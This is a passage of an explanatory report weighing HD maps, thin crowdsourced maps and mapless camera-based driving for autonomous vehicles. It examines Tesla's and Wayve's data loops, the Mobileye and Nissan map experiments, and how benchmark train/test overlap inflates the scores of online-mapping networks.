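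Kendall divides driving into safety, flow (how smooth the ride is) and utility, which covers navigation, signs and the meaning of road markings. He says safety and flow vary little between countries. Utility doesn't transfer as well. When Wayve moved from Britain to the United States, it needed hundreds of hours of new data to get within 10% of its best performance. Germany took less because the model had already learned to drive on the right, though it had to unlearn the American habit of turning right at a red light.

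Kendall himself says that a general driving model is weakest at signs, lane meanings and local rules, which an HD map stores. He expects the gap to shrink because each new market has needed much less data than the one before. That is reasonable for national rules, which apply at thousands of junctions, but less convincing for a junction that resembles no other.

### Does a car that can check its map still need one?

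Behind these talks is an argument that an HD map is superfluous, even where a company can afford it. Put step by step, it runs:

1. Roads change without notice, so every stored map is sometimes wrong.
2. A safe car must therefore notice when its map is wrong.
3. To notice, it must be able to read the road from live perception alone.
4. A car that can read the road unaided gains no ability from a map, only a cost and another source of error.

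Waymo would accept that maps go out of date and that a car has to notice when they do, since its own cars compare the map with their sensors. The claim that a car must read the whole road to notice a change is weaker, because confirming an expected feature is easier than finding it without a map. A car that expects a stop line 20 metres ahead only has to confirm that the paint is there. Without the map, it has to pick the line out from other marks and decide which lane it belongs to. A row of cones across a mapped lane is enough to show that something has changed, even if the car can't work out the new layout. It can then slow down or ask for help, although a car that did this at every set of road works would be a nuisance.

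The bigger problem is the phrase "can read the road". A car may read 999 junctions out of 1,000 correctly and still need help with the other one. Suppose live perception misreads one junction in 1,000, the map is wrong at one in 1,000, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. (The rates are invented.) Over a million junctions, a car without a map misreads 1,000 and gets no warning. For a car with both:

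- perception is wrong and the map right at 999 junctions
- the map is wrong and perception right at 999
- both are wrong at one.

The two sources disagree 1,998 times, and each time the car can at least detect that there is an error. If it picks the correct source in 90% of those cases, it makes about 200 errors, plus the one where both sources are wrong. If it picks no better than chance, it makes 1,000 errors, the same as the car without a map.

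If the map is wrong at one junction in 100, the map and live perception disagree 10,980 times, and perception is right in most of those cases. The car has to pick the correct source about 91% of the time just to match a car without a map. So Musk's complaint about brittleness is fair for a badly maintained map. But it doesn't follow that a well-maintained map adds no ability, unless live perception almost never errs or the car can't tell which source is right.

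A defender of mapless driving could reply that map errors and perception errors are related, because a system that trains with a map may learn to rely on it and get worse at live perception. This is plausible, but neither Karpathy nor Elluswamy offers a measurement. Tesla also accepts the case for redundancy in its hardware. Elluswamy says each car has two computers that run copies of the network and cross-check each other. That protects against a broken chip, but two copies of a network processing the same video will tend to miss the same stop sign, whereas a map's errors have different causes.

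*MP3* (2021), which presents a system that drives without HD maps, draws a more cautious conclusion than Tesla does. It accepts that HD maps make motion planning significantly safer and recommends mapless driving as a fail-safe for when localization fails or the map is out of date. It adds that the same technology might eventually allow self-driving at larger scale and lower cost. Karpathy's argument about upkeep still holds, because a map that nobody can afford to maintain doesn't help anyone. But his argument is about cost and coverage, and doesn't establish whether the car would be safer with a good map.

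### How a fleet collects rare scenes

A company without HD maps has to deal with a half-hidden stop sign by improving its model, which takes many similar examples. *Autonomy 2.0* (Jain, Del Pero and colleagues, 2021), written at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argued that the conventional way of building self-driving software had too many bottlenecks to reach the scale needed to handle the long tail of rare situations. It proposed software that learns from human driving, simulation built from recorded data, and cheap, large-scale data collection. Tesla collects its data from customers' cars.

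Karpathy's favourite example was the stop sign, which seems like the easiest object on the road to recognise. Roboflow (2020), a computer-vision company's blog, and seattletacomatom (2020), in *Workshop on Scalability in Autonomous Driving*, describe the variants he showed. The last column of the table adds what an HD map could contribute.

| Stop sign | What the car has to work out | What a stored map could settle |
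|---|---|---|
| Half hidden by leaves | That there is a sign at all | The sign's position |
| Not mounted on a post | That it is a real sign | The sign's position |
| Straight ahead, but only for a left-turning lane | Which lane has to stop | The lane it applies to |
| On a barrier or gate | Whether the barrier is closed | That there is a barrier |
| On a school bus | Whether the sign is active | Nothing |
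| In a road worker's hand | Whether it applies to this car now | Nothing |

Every company has to handle the situations in the bottom two rows through live perception. Karpathy bet that a system good enough for those would also handle the rest.

The collection works as a loop:

1. **Find a weakness and write a trigger.** A trigger is a small program that flags one kind of scene. In a patent application by Karpathy, whose abstract Electrek quotes, a small classifier takes an intermediate result from the network already running in the car and gives the scene a score. The main network has done most of the computing by then, so the extra work is small.
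2. **Upload the scene.** If the score is high enough, the car sends some of its sensor data to Tesla. Tesla gathered its images of signs behind foliage this way.
3. **Label it.** Software at Tesla runs through each video forwards and backwards, using networks too large for the car, and people correct the result. Hindsight helps a great deal here. Two seconds after a tree hides a sign, the car may have a clear view of it, which tells the labeller what was behind the leaves in the earlier frames.
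4. **Retrain the network** on the larger dataset.
5. **Run it in shadow mode.** The new network runs silently in customers' cars without controlling them. Tesla compares its output with the old network's and with what the driver did, and disagreements supply new scenes for the next round.
6. **Test it on a growing set of hard cases.** Karpathy's team put as much effort into choosing test images as training images. Tesla can now also replay old failures in a simulator. Elluswamy showed a scene in which an earlier version had passed too close to a pedestrian, and a newer one gave more room.

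TechTalks reports that Tesla ran this loop seven times for a 2021 project on judging the distance and speed of objects without radar. The team took four months to develop more than 200 triggers, and ended up with a million 10-second videos containing 6 billion labelled objects.

The loop has an advantage over a map because retraining the network once improves how it recognises half-hidden signs on every road, including roads that nobody has surveyed. The network can also predict what is out of view. Musk said in 2019 that Tesla's network predicted the path of the road round bends it couldn't see, because it had learned how such roads usually continue. This is a kind of prior too, but it comes from similar roads elsewhere and not, like a map's, from the place itself. At the junction with the hidden stop sign, the network can therefore learn only that junctions like this one often have a sign.

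Someone also has to think of the triggers. When an audience member asked in 2021 whether Tesla could automate this, Karpathy said it would be very tricky, because general triggers don't represent the system's actual errors well and a person has to realise that, say, tunnel entrances are a problem. By 2025 Elluswamy was also describing a more general method, which constantly compares the network's prediction with what actually happened. If the network predicts that the car will carry straight on and the driver stops, the car has probably met something the network missed, even if nobody had thought of a trigger for it. But if the driver doesn't notice the hidden sign either, the prediction matches the driver's action and the car doesn't collect the scene.

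### What a larger fleet is worth

Tesla claims that no competitor can match its supply of rare events. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* gives Elluswamy's figure of 500 years of driving every day. That is about 4.4 million hours, or roughly 130 million miles at an assumed average of 30 mph. At that rate, Tesla's cars would encounter an event that happens once in 100 million miles about nine times a week. A robotaxi fleet driving an assumed 5 million miles a week would encounter it once in 20 weeks.

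Tesla can't keep most of this data, which Elluswamy says is more than the company could ever store. A robotaxi company can search all of its own logs, as Waymo did to build its dataset of difficult scenes, but Tesla gets only the events its triggers catch. If they caught one event in ten, Tesla would still collect about one a week, some 18 times as many as the smaller fleet. Tesla therefore has an advantage even on unfavourable assumptions, and it is largest for rare situations that are also short-lived, which no survey can find in advance.

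It is an advantage over Waymo but not over maps in general, because Mobileye uses the same kind of fleet data to build a map. No technical obstacle prevents a company from using one fleet for both purposes.

Tesla has the larger fleet overall, but in September 2026, as it prepared to launch its two-seat Cybercab in Austin, it still trailed Waymo in both robotaxis and completed trips (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Most of Tesla's miles come from cars with a person at the wheel, whose corrections can hide the software's errors.

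Wayve doesn't sell cars, so it can't make Tesla's argument. It collects recordings from dashcams, commercial fleets, manufacturers and robot operators, and Kendall values variety more than volume. Wayve's software groups similar scenes and picks out the unusual ones, so people have less need to imagine each problem in advance. Kendall says "loads" of corner cases are still hard for his cars, often because two unusual things happen at once. A fleet that encounters each of them every day may still rarely encounter both together.

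### What mapless cars still store

Both companies use some kind of map. Karpathy said in 2020 that Tesla builds maps and combines them with vision in many ways, but that its cars can't rely on them to navigate because they aren't accurate to the centimetre. Tesla's current network takes in navigation maps and the route for the next few miles, according to the post that Wallstreetcn translated. Elluswamy again named "maps and navigation" among its inputs in June 2026.

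Owners' sites give more detail, though none of it comes from Tesla. Not Tesla App's *Tesla Navigation Maps* describes downloads of several gigabytes that include street-level data and speed limits. In April 2023, Drive Tesla reported that a hacker known as greentheonly had found that Tesla also changes its maps between these downloads, using data from the fleet. Not Tesla App's *Tesla Hacker Reveals How Maps Are Augmented with Fleet Data Between Updates* says the cars report detected speed limits and actual speeds every two minutes. So Tesla has its own crowdsourced map, though apparently a much coarser one than Mobileye's.

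The thesis *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) says Wayve's approach no longer relies on an HD map, but the driving network it describes received a route map showing where the car should go.

It is less clear whether Tesla prepares detailed maps of the areas where its robotaxis run. *Tesla is mapping Austin, Texas for Robotaxi service and Cybertruck FSD* (2025), an article on the fan site Tesla Oracle, reported that Teslas with equipment on their roofs were driving all over the city around the time of the launch. The site guessed that one device was a lidar or mapping unit and the other a rig for validating data. Developers also use lidar to check how well their cameras judge distance, so the sightings don't show that Tesla was making an HD map or that its robotaxis use one.

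"Mapless" is therefore accurate only in the narrow sense that *MP3* gives it, driving without HD maps. How much the difference matters depends on what the coarser map contains. Some people who have examined Tesla's software claim that the data a car receives with its route include stop signs, crossings and lanes, but Tesla has not confirmed this. If they are right, a Tesla approaching the hidden stop sign could have a reason to slow down before its cameras detect the sign. A position accurate to a few metres would be enough for that, though it would be too imprecise to keep the car in its lane.

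A trained network also stores some information about places. If thousands of cars upload clips from the same junction, the retrained model may memorize details specific to that junction. Kendall says that with unlimited training data a driving model would be a lookup table, although he considers that neither affordable nor technically feasible. This information would be much harder to check than a map, because a reviewer can't open the network, find the stop line and confirm that it is in the right place.

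## The case for thinner maps that live perception corrects

Tesla's cars load a navigation map, and Waymo's cars check their HD map against their sensors, so both companies already mix stored and live information. Another group, including Mobileye and research teams at Mercedes-Benz and Nissan, treats the choice as a question of how much to store. They would keep in the map only what is hard to see from the car and changes slowly, such as how the roads connect or where traffic normally drives. The car would infer the rest from live perception and correct the map where it is wrong.

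### What a thin map can hold

The thinnest version uses a standard-definition (SD) map as a rough outline. *NavMapFusion* (Monninger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) feeds only the road lines from OpenStreetMap into an online mapping network. The network starts with random lines and refines them over a few rounds. In each round, it compares its lines with the stored roads and then with the camera images, so the images can correct errors that came from the stored map.

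The result is given in mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a system finds the right features in the right place without false alarms. The test roads did not appear in the training data.

| Distance covered ahead | Cameras only | Cameras and SD map |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| 40 m | 20.9 | 21.9 |
| 50 m | 22.4 | 26.6 |
| 60 m | 11.8 | 18.0 |
| 75 m | 6.1 | 9.6 |

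(From 50 metres on, the scoring tolerated larger position errors, which is why the scores don't fall steadily.)

The SD map adds nothing at 30 metres, but at 75 metres, a little over five seconds away at 50 km/h, it raises the score by more than half, to 9.6 out of 100. A map with that score is still very poor, and a car could use it for little more than early warning of a junction.

An SD map also omits road markings and kerbs, so *Driver2Map* (2026) adds satellite images. However, a tree that hides a stop sign from the driver may well hide the stop line from a satellite.

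A second kind of thin map stores driving lines, the paths cars follow along each lane and through each junction. Many junctions have no paint in the middle, so a camera can't read these paths off the road there. Shon, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at Nissan in *D2HDMap*.

A fleet can also store its own past detections. Chen and colleagues describe HRMapNet, which builds a city-wide map from earlier drives and loads the part around the car's current position. Nobody has to survey or annotate anything. A car that passes in winter might record the sign behind the tree for one that passes in summer. But if every car misses the sign, the stored map will lack it too.

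### Mobileye's map from ordinary cars

Mobileye has the main commercial version of a thinner map. Cars with its cameras detect road features as they drive and send short summaries of them instead of video. Mobileye's *Road Experience Management* reports a data rate of 10 kilobytes per kilometre. At that rate, one pass over the roughly 0.8 million miles of major road in the United States produces about 13 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Mobileye's servers automatically combine many passes into a map.

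Besides positions, the map stores the traffic speeds and light-to-lane links already mentioned, and Mobileye's annual report for 2025 also lists drivable paths and right of way. Traffic can reveal the light-to-lane links without an annotator. If cars in the left lane keep moving off when a particular light turns green, that light probably governs their lane. Mobileye's *The Why and How of Making HD Maps for Automated Vehicles* also presents the map as a backup when a stop sign has been knocked over.

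A crowdsourced map can even cover some temporary situations. Mobileye says that once a few cars have reported orange warning signs and traffic moving out of a closed lane, the map can warn later cars about the road works before they arrive. The first few cars get no warning, as with Waymo's updates.

It is debatable whether Mobileye's map is thin. It leaves out photographs and doesn't aim for precise global coordinates, but it has lanes, rules and links, and the company's annual report calls it a high-definition map. Mobileye has reduced the labour of mapping more than the map's contents. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotating HD maps of 60 square kilometres in Germany took about 10,000 working hours, or some 160 hours per square kilometre. At that rate, a city of 100 square kilometres would take 16,000 hours, about nine years'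 work for one person. Those maps are unusually complete, so a company could manage with less, but it would have to keep paying for updates.

Mobileye's coverage is less certain than its publicity suggests. In July 2026, the company claimed to cover 95% of public roads, but in its annual report it claims over 95% only for motorways, trunk roads and primary roads, and "a large majority" of other types. The difference matters because many odd junctions are on minor roads.

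Mobileye's map has also had little testing in driverless cars. By the end of 2025, the company had delivered more than 350,000 SuperVision systems, which use the map but require a driver to watch the road. Its annual report describes its driverless system as still in development, testing and validation. Mobileye plans to put about 100 of its own robotaxis into a large American city from 2027, according to CNA's *Self-driving tech supplier Mobileye plans US robotaxi service next year*.

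### D2HDMap, step by step

Nissan's experiment is small but shows clearly what a thin map can and can't contribute. The network has to draw lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings within 30 metres ahead and behind and 15 metres to each side. It works like this:

1. Six cameras photograph the surroundings, and the network converts the images into features laid out on an overhead grid.
2. Using the car's estimated position, the software loads the nearby driving lines. It also loads the network's own recent predictions.
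3. It draws both sets of lines as overhead images and stacks them. From these the network forms its first guesses about where the dividers, edges and crossings are.
4. The network compares those guesses with the camera features and outputs corrected lines.
5. The software saves the new lines at their estimated position on the map, ready for the next round.

Shon and colleagues took the lines in step 2 from lane centre lines that annotators had already drawn in nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. Lines taken from real traffic would be messier, since drivers cut corners and swerve round parked vans.

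The researchers tested the network on roads it had not trained on, with the driving lines and then without them. They did the same with a version that had trained with a full HD map.

| Stored information | Dividers | Road edges | Crossings | Overall mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving lines | 48.6 | 63.3 | 22.4 | 44.8 |
| Same network, lines removed | 35.4 | 55.1 | 22.9 | 37.8 |
| Full HD map | 92.9 | 85.2 | 63.9 | 80.7 |
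| Same network, map removed | 36.4 | 55.1 | 23.7 | 38.4 |

The driving lines add 7 points overall, all from dividers and edges, which run alongside the cars' path. The lines don't help with crossings, which cut across that path. MapDiffusion, the best earlier network in the comparison, scored 32.9 on crossings with no stored map, about 10 points more than D2HDMap.

The network with the full HD map scored 80.7, but its map already contained the lines it had to predict, with no errors or recent changes. Shon and colleagues suspect that it learned to copy the map instead of reading the road, because its score fell by 42 points when they removed the map. The driving-line network's score fell much less, which they count in its favour. But without stored data the two networks score almost the same, so the driving-line network doesn't seem to be better at reading the road.

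They also claim that training with driving lines can improve live perception when no lines are available. To show that, they would need to compare against the same network trained with no stored map, which they don't do. Their figures for a second dataset, Argoverse 2, don't help because they are inconsistent. The text gives 57.0 for the network with its driving lines, while the results table gives 65.7.

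### How precisely the car must know its position

To imitate faulty localization, Shon and colleagues added random errors to the car's estimated position and heading during training. They drew the errors from bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations of up to 2 metres and 5 degrees. They used the same wrong estimate to load the driving lines and to save the new predictions, as a real car would. At 30 metres ahead of the car, a heading error of 5 degrees shifts a line sideways by 2.6 metres, nearly the width of a lane.

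This training helped. Under the largest errors the network scored 32.3, against 25.4 for one that had trained with perfect positions. But position error can still wipe out the benefit of the map. With a standard deviation of half a metre and no rotation, the score was 38.8, barely above the 37.8 that the network reached with no driving lines. At 1 metre it was 36.0. (The comparison is slightly unfair to the lines, because the error also corrupts the network's memory of its own predictions.)

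A map of driving lines may take little storage, but the car must know its position to well under a metre to use it. Driving lines aren't marked on the road, so the car can't find its position by matching what it sees against them. It needs landmarks from another map or very accurate satellite positioning.

The SD skeleton tolerates position errors better. After Monninger and colleagues trained their network with position errors of about 1 metre, its score did not drop with errors of up to 3 metres.

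### A harder task in German cities

Drivers have to recognize much more than dividers, edges and crossings. Schwarzkopf and colleagues set a harder task with KITScenes, a dataset they recorded in Karlsruhe, Frankfurt and Sindelfingen. They score networks on 46 kinds of feature, including stop lines, traffic lights and 18 types of sign.

MapTRv2, a widely used camera-only network, scored 29.9 on nuScenes in Shon and colleagues' comparison but only 8.2 on KITScenes, where it was the best of the networks without a stored map. SDTagNet, which also uses a standard-definition (SD) map, scored 9.3 on KITScenes. Schwarzkopf and colleagues conclude that structured prior knowledge becomes more valuable as the task approaches real-world complexity.

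That may be right, but a lead of 1.1 points between two different networks is weak evidence for it. To show that the map's value grows, they would need to run SDTagNet with and without its map on both an easy task and a hard one, and they didn't run it without the map. SDTagNet also did worse than MapTRv2 on lane centre lines and on road infrastructure such as kerbs and walls. Several of the researchers also helped develop SDTagNet, so an independent test would be useful.

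### Remembering odd places cheaply

The best reason to want a thin map is that it would help a car through a junction where five roads meet and a tram line runs through the middle. Stored driving lines would show the car how traffic gets through, and a crowdsourced map could collect those lines without a survey car.

A map with fewer entries has fewer that can become outdated. As an invented example, suppose a detailed map stores 20 features at a junction, and each has an independent 1% chance of changing in a year. The chance that at least one is out of date after a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With five features, it is about 5%, and lower if the mapmaker picks the five that change least.

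The saving is real only if those five include the ones the car needs. The table compares the SD and driving-line maps, in the versions the researchers tested, with Mobileye's map and a fleet memory.

| Feature | SD skeleton | Driving lines | Mobileye's map | Fleet memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path through an odd junction | Roads only | Yes | Yes | If the network can infer it |
| Stop line | No | No | Yes, as a stopping point | If the network detects it |
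| Which light governs which lane | No | No | Yes | If the network works out the link |
| Level crossing | No | No | Not in the annual report's list | If the network detects it |

The two thinnest maps fail this test. A driving line runs straight over a level crossing without marking the rails. Some of this is easy to repair, because OpenStreetMap can include level crossings and stop signs as labelled points where volunteers have added them. Monninger and colleagues discarded these points along with everything else except the roads.

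Without those entries, live perception has to find the features. KITScenes includes both stop lines and the crossbuck, the X-shaped sign at a level crossing, but Schwarzkopf and colleagues report scores only for broader groups. The best score for traffic signs as a group was 2.3 out of 100. The scoring is strict because a network has to place each sign within 1.5 metres at most and name its type. A detector that only had to notice a sign would probably do much better, but these results don't justify leaving a level crossing off a map.

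Leaving stop lines and level crossings off the map also saves little storage. A stop line needs only two points and a reference to its lane. The expense is in keeping the map correct, and these features seldom move. They belong on the map under the rule that supporters of thinner maps propose, which is to store what is hard to see and slow to change. Shon and colleagues themselves suggest that stop lines would be a better clue to pedestrian crossings than driving lines are.

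A thin map also changes what the car can infer from a gap. If a complete HD map shows no stop sign, there probably isn't one, but if the map never stores stop signs, the gap shouldn't change the car's estimate of whether one is there. Networks don't automatically make this distinction. In one night scene from Monninger and colleagues, OpenStreetMap lacked a left turn and the network missed it, but the version without a map missed it too, so the map may not have caused the error. However, when they deleted stored roads at random, the network did worse than with no map once more than 70% were missing. Deleting 10% of roads during training made the network more robust, with little loss when the map was complete.

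### How the other two sides can reply

Defenders of full HD maps can point to the table of missing features. Thinning tends to remove whatever is laborious to record, including the links between lights and lanes, which are important. A robotaxi company with only a few cities to map may well be able to afford the labour, and full maps can also be corrected live, as Waymo's fleet does by sharing map changes. This argument is weaker for a carmaker whose customers drive anywhere, and judging by Mobileye's map, some of the laborious information may not need an annotator.

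Supporters of mapless driving can accept the skeleton map, since Tesla and Wayve already use something similar, but they object to anything that needs a precise position. The D2HDMap results support that objection, because an error of about a metre cancelled the map's benefit. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that relying heavily on stored maps limits how well a system copes with new places and rare scenarios. A mapless company could also argue that better networks and more data will erase a 7-point advantage.

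That may well happen for dividers and road edges. It is less likely for the stop sign behind the tree, because no camera can detect it from 100 metres away, however well its network is trained.

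## How well live perception reads roads it has not seen

Lane lines, road edges and crossings in plain view are a fairer test of live perception than the stop sign behind the tree. On nuScenes, the usual public dataset, the camera-only network MapTRv2 scores 60.95 out of 100 for drawing them. But *Failure Modes for Deep Learning–Based Online Mapping* (Hubbertz, Han and Meisen, 2026) reports that when the same network was trained on some streets and tested on others, it scored 24.96 with one division of the streets and 28.53 with another. On a road that is new to it, a car without an HD map depends on how well its network reads streets it was not trained on.

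### How researchers score an inferred road

A mapping network draws each feature as a row of points seen from above. Researchers usually compare a drawn line with the annotated line by Chamfer distance. To calculate it, they average the distance from each drawn point to the nearest point on the annotated line, do the same in the other direction, and then average the two results.

Suppose a lane line runs straight ahead of the car, with only three points on it to keep the sum short. The network's line is 0.3 metres to one side at the car, 0.6 metres to one side 10 metres ahead, and 1.5 metres to one side 20 metres ahead. In either direction the average is

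(0.3 + 0.6 + 1.5) / 3 = 0.8 metres

Researchers normally apply limits of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres, so this line is wrong at the strictest limit and right at the other two. At each limit, they rank all the drawn lines by the network's confidence and combine the precision and recall at each point down the list into an average precision. The mean average precision (mAP) is the average of these scores over the limits and the kinds of feature. If the test contained only this line, the network would score 0, 100 and 100 at the three limits, giving an mAP of 67.

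The Chamfer distance is low for a line that ends half a lane from where it should be. It also ignores the order of the points, so a line that doubles back on itself can still pass. Hubbertz and colleagues therefore add a stricter measure, the discrete Fréchet distance. If two people walk along the two lines from start to finish, free to wait but not to turn back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest rope that could join them the whole way. In the example, the lines end 1.5 metres apart, so the Fréchet distance is 1.5 metres, almost double the Chamfer distance.

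The usual nuScenes test covers only lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings, so a network could score 100 on it without detecting stop signs or working out which traffic light governs which lane.

### Streets that were already in the training data

nuScenes consists of about 1,000 short drives from roughly 5 square kilometres of Boston and Singapore. Its makers put some drives in the training set and others in the validation set, which researchers use for scoring. This works well for testing whether a network can detect cars and pedestrians, because different ones are there on each drive. But the kerbs are the same every time.

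Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *StreamMapNet*, reported that more than 84% of the validation locations in nuScenes also appear in the training set, as do 54% of those in Argoverse 2, a dataset from six American cities. When they used Roddick and Cipolla's (2020) split of nuScenes, which separates training and validation locations, their network fell from 62.9 to 33.9 mAP, and the older MapTR fell from 48.7 to 20.9. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) later published a more detailed analysis in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, with new splits for both datasets that researchers now use widely.

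One example is hard to explain unless MapTR had memorized streets from its training data. It drew a road edge that was completely hidden in the camera images, and a lane divider on the far side of some trucks and barriers. MapTR uses images from a single moment, so it couldn't have relied on a view captured a few seconds earlier. When it was trained on streets separate from the test streets, it drew neither.

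Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, measured how common this is. They used NAVSIM, a set of driving scenes from four cities, and DiffusionDrive, a driving network that also predicts a map. About 65% of the area it had to map was out of view. They scored each predicted map by its overlap with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What DiffusionDrive drew | Trained with the usual split | Trained on separate streets |
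|---|---|---|
| Road in view | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Road out of view | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Lane centre lines in view | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Lane centre lines out of view | 0.35 | 0.10 |

With the usual split between training and test data, the network drew hidden road about as well as visible road, and hidden lane centre lines slightly better than visible ones. Skill at reading camera images would not produce that pattern, so part of what looked like live perception was a map stored in the network's weights, the numbers set during training.

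Such a map can even override the cameras. In one scene, Poh and colleagues found drivable ground that the annotated map left out. Networks trained on separate streets drew it, but networks trained on drives past the same place left it out, as the annotation did. A network trained that way might also keep drawing an old junction after the city had rebuilt it, the same fault that supporters of mapless driving find in HD maps.

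Two years after Yuan and colleagues' warning, *Polymap* (2025) observed that most methods still used the original nuScenes split. *MapLightning* (2026) uses the split from Lilja and colleagues by default. *ReSMap* (2026), which also uses satellite images, reports 84.9 mAP on the original split but warns that the figure may overstate how well the method generalizes. A score in the 80s on nuScenes is therefore a poor guide to how well a car would perform in a new town.

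### A remembered place or a familiar shape

A network might do badly on a new street because its training data did not include that street, or because the data included no road of that shape. Hubbertz and colleagues tried to separate these effects. They trained MapTRv2 on the original splits and on two splits that use different streets for training and testing (Near Extrapolation, from Lilja and colleagues, and the StreamMapNet split, used by Yuan and colleagues). They also trained it on a "geometric" split, whose test roads differ in shape from the training roads as much as possible.

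| Dataset and split | Validation scenes within 5 m of a training scene | mAP | Median Fréchet error |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, original | 79.47% | 60.95 | 1.94 m |
| nuScenes, Near Extrapolation | 0.95% | 24.96 | 4.07 m |
| nuScenes, StreamMapNet | 0% | 28.53 | 3.24 m |
| nuScenes, geometric | 8.53% | 28.37 | 4.17 m |
| Argoverse 2, original | 44.89% | 63.97 | 1.77 m |
| Argoverse 2, Near Extrapolation | 0% | 49.53 | 2.40 m |
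| Argoverse 2, StreamMapNet | 0% | 57.61 | 2.13 m |
| Argoverse 2, geometric | 4.73% | 34.13 | 2.59 m |

The table alone can't separate place from shape, because streets close to a training street also tend to resemble it. So they went further:

1. For each validation scene, they found the distance to the nearest training scene and called it near if that was 5 metres or less.
2. They compared the scene's true map with every training map. They paired up the lines that fitted best, averaged the Fréchet distances, and added a penalty for every line without a partner. The lowest result showed how unfamiliar the scene's shape was.
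3. To isolate memory of places, they picked near and far scenes with the same spread of shape scores and compared the network's errors on the two groups.
4. To isolate shape, they took only the far scenes, sorted them by unfamiliarity and measured how fast the error grew.

Both effects appeared. On the original nuScenes split, MapTRv2's median error was 25% higher at far scenes than at near scenes whose shapes were equally familiar, and the difference was 57% for a related network, MapQR. On Argoverse 2 the differences were smaller, at 7% for MapTRv2 and 14% for MapQR. Among the far nuScenes scenes, MapTRv2's error also grew by about 0.2 metres for each extra metre of difference in shape.

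A 25% increase looks small beside the full rise in error between the original split and Near Extrapolation, from 1.94 to 4.07 metres. Remembered places may therefore explain less of the loss of accuracy than the first reports implied, although the matching in step 3 probably understates their effect. Memory helps most where a training drive recorded almost exactly the same view, and those scenes have very familiar shapes. Few far scenes have shapes that familiar, so the matching leaves out many of the best-remembered scenes. The variety of the training roads also matters. On both datasets, the StreamMapNet split has more varied training roads than Near Extrapolation, and MapTRv2 does better on it.

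The geometric split is the closest test here of a case like the five-way junction with a tram line through the middle. On Argoverse 2, MapTRv2 scored another 15 points lower on it than on Near Extrapolation, even though a few of the split's test scenes are close to training scenes. If that result holds up, mapping networks are weakest at rare features tied to a particular place, where a stored map needs only one correct entry. But the median Fréchet error on Argoverse 2 rose only from 2.40 to 2.59 metres, and on nuScenes the geometric split was no harder by mAP than the other two. The two datasets are also small, so they can't contain many truly odd junctions.

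### Whether more data closes the gap

Tesla and Wayve train on far more than 1,000 short drives, so their networks may read new roads much better than the networks tested here. Results on Argoverse 2, which covers about 17 square kilometres to nuScenes' 5, give this some support. In Lilja and colleagues' tests, separating the training and test streets cut MapTRv2's score from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes, but only from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. When they held out whole cities, it averaged 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2. Yuan and colleagues point out that Argoverse 2 also has more cameras, with higher resolution and a higher viewpoint. Even so, a network trained on more cities seems to do better in a new one, which agrees with what Wayve's chief executive says about entering new countries.

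More recordings of the same streets help much less. Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many images from the same nuScenes drives. Its score rose by as much as 24.9 points on the original split, but by 0.7 at most on separate streets. The extra images mostly helped the model memorize the Boston and Singapore streets it was trained on. Hubbertz and colleagues removed about 40% of the training scenes because their layouts nearly duplicated others. The score rose slightly on Near Extrapolation, from 24.96 to 26.46, and fell by about half a point on the StreamMapNet split.

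Miles driven are therefore a poor measure of how much a fleet's data helps a network read new roads, because much of what Tesla's cars record must be the same commutes. The number of different junctions recorded would be a better measure. That number is presumably still enormous, and public datasets can't show how well a network reads new roads after training on that many.

The gap between familiar and new streets persists on the larger dataset and in newer networks. *SDTagNet* (2025) reports scores 15 to 20 points higher on the overlapping Argoverse 2 split than on separate streets, and concludes that there is still significant geographic overfitting. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) gives the network aerial photographs, then tests it on nuScenes scenes inside and outside its training area. For a mapped area of 100 by 50 metres, it scored 90.1 inside and 39.3 outside. Both scores come from the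 same trained network, but over 90% of the validation scenes were inside, so the second score rests on few scenes.

The low scores on KITScenes, the German dataset, are hard to compare with these because the task is harder. Leakage between training and validation scenes cannot have inflated the scores, because Schwarzkopf and colleagues kept the two sets at least 40 metres apart. They also withhold all maps of the final test area, so no network can have learned them.

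A mapless company could also reply that a leak, though it spoils a benchmark, might help in real traffic. If a fleet has recorded nearly every road its customers use, most of their drives will be on roads from the training data, and a network that has memorized those roads will drive better on them. This is probably true of busy roads. But the network would then be relying on a stored map, and it would have memorized the least about quiet roads that few cars had recorded.

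### Driving well with a poor map

Supporters of end-to-end driving can also argue that all these scores measure the wrong thing, because a driver can get through a junction safely without being able to sketch it, and perhaps a network can too.

Poh and colleagues used NAVSIM to test how well live perception reads unfamiliar roads. A network receives a recorded moment and plans the next four seconds of driving, and a simulation checks the plan while the other traffic repeats its recorded movements. The score, out of 100, covers collisions, near misses, progress and comfort, but a plan that leaves the road scores zero. In the usual split between training and test data, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene.

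Each network was trained twice, once on the usual split and once on streets separate from the test streets, and both versions were tested on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither version had trained on those scenes, but the version trained on the usual split had in most cases trained on another drive past the same place.

| Network | Score, usual split | Score, separate streets | Scenes scoring zero, usual split | Scenes scoring zero, separate streets |
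|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4% | 30.1% |

Driving suffered far less than mapping did. DrivoR, which never draws a map, still scored almost 90 at places that were new to it, and Poh and colleagues show a case in which networks drove well despite drawing a poor map. That supports the end-to-end side. But averages hide the kind of error that matters for safety. For both DiffusionDrive and DrivoR, the share of scenes scoring zero roughly doubled, while their scores in the remaining scenes hardly changed. (These are deliberately difficult scenes, so the percentages aren't failure rates for ordinary driving.)

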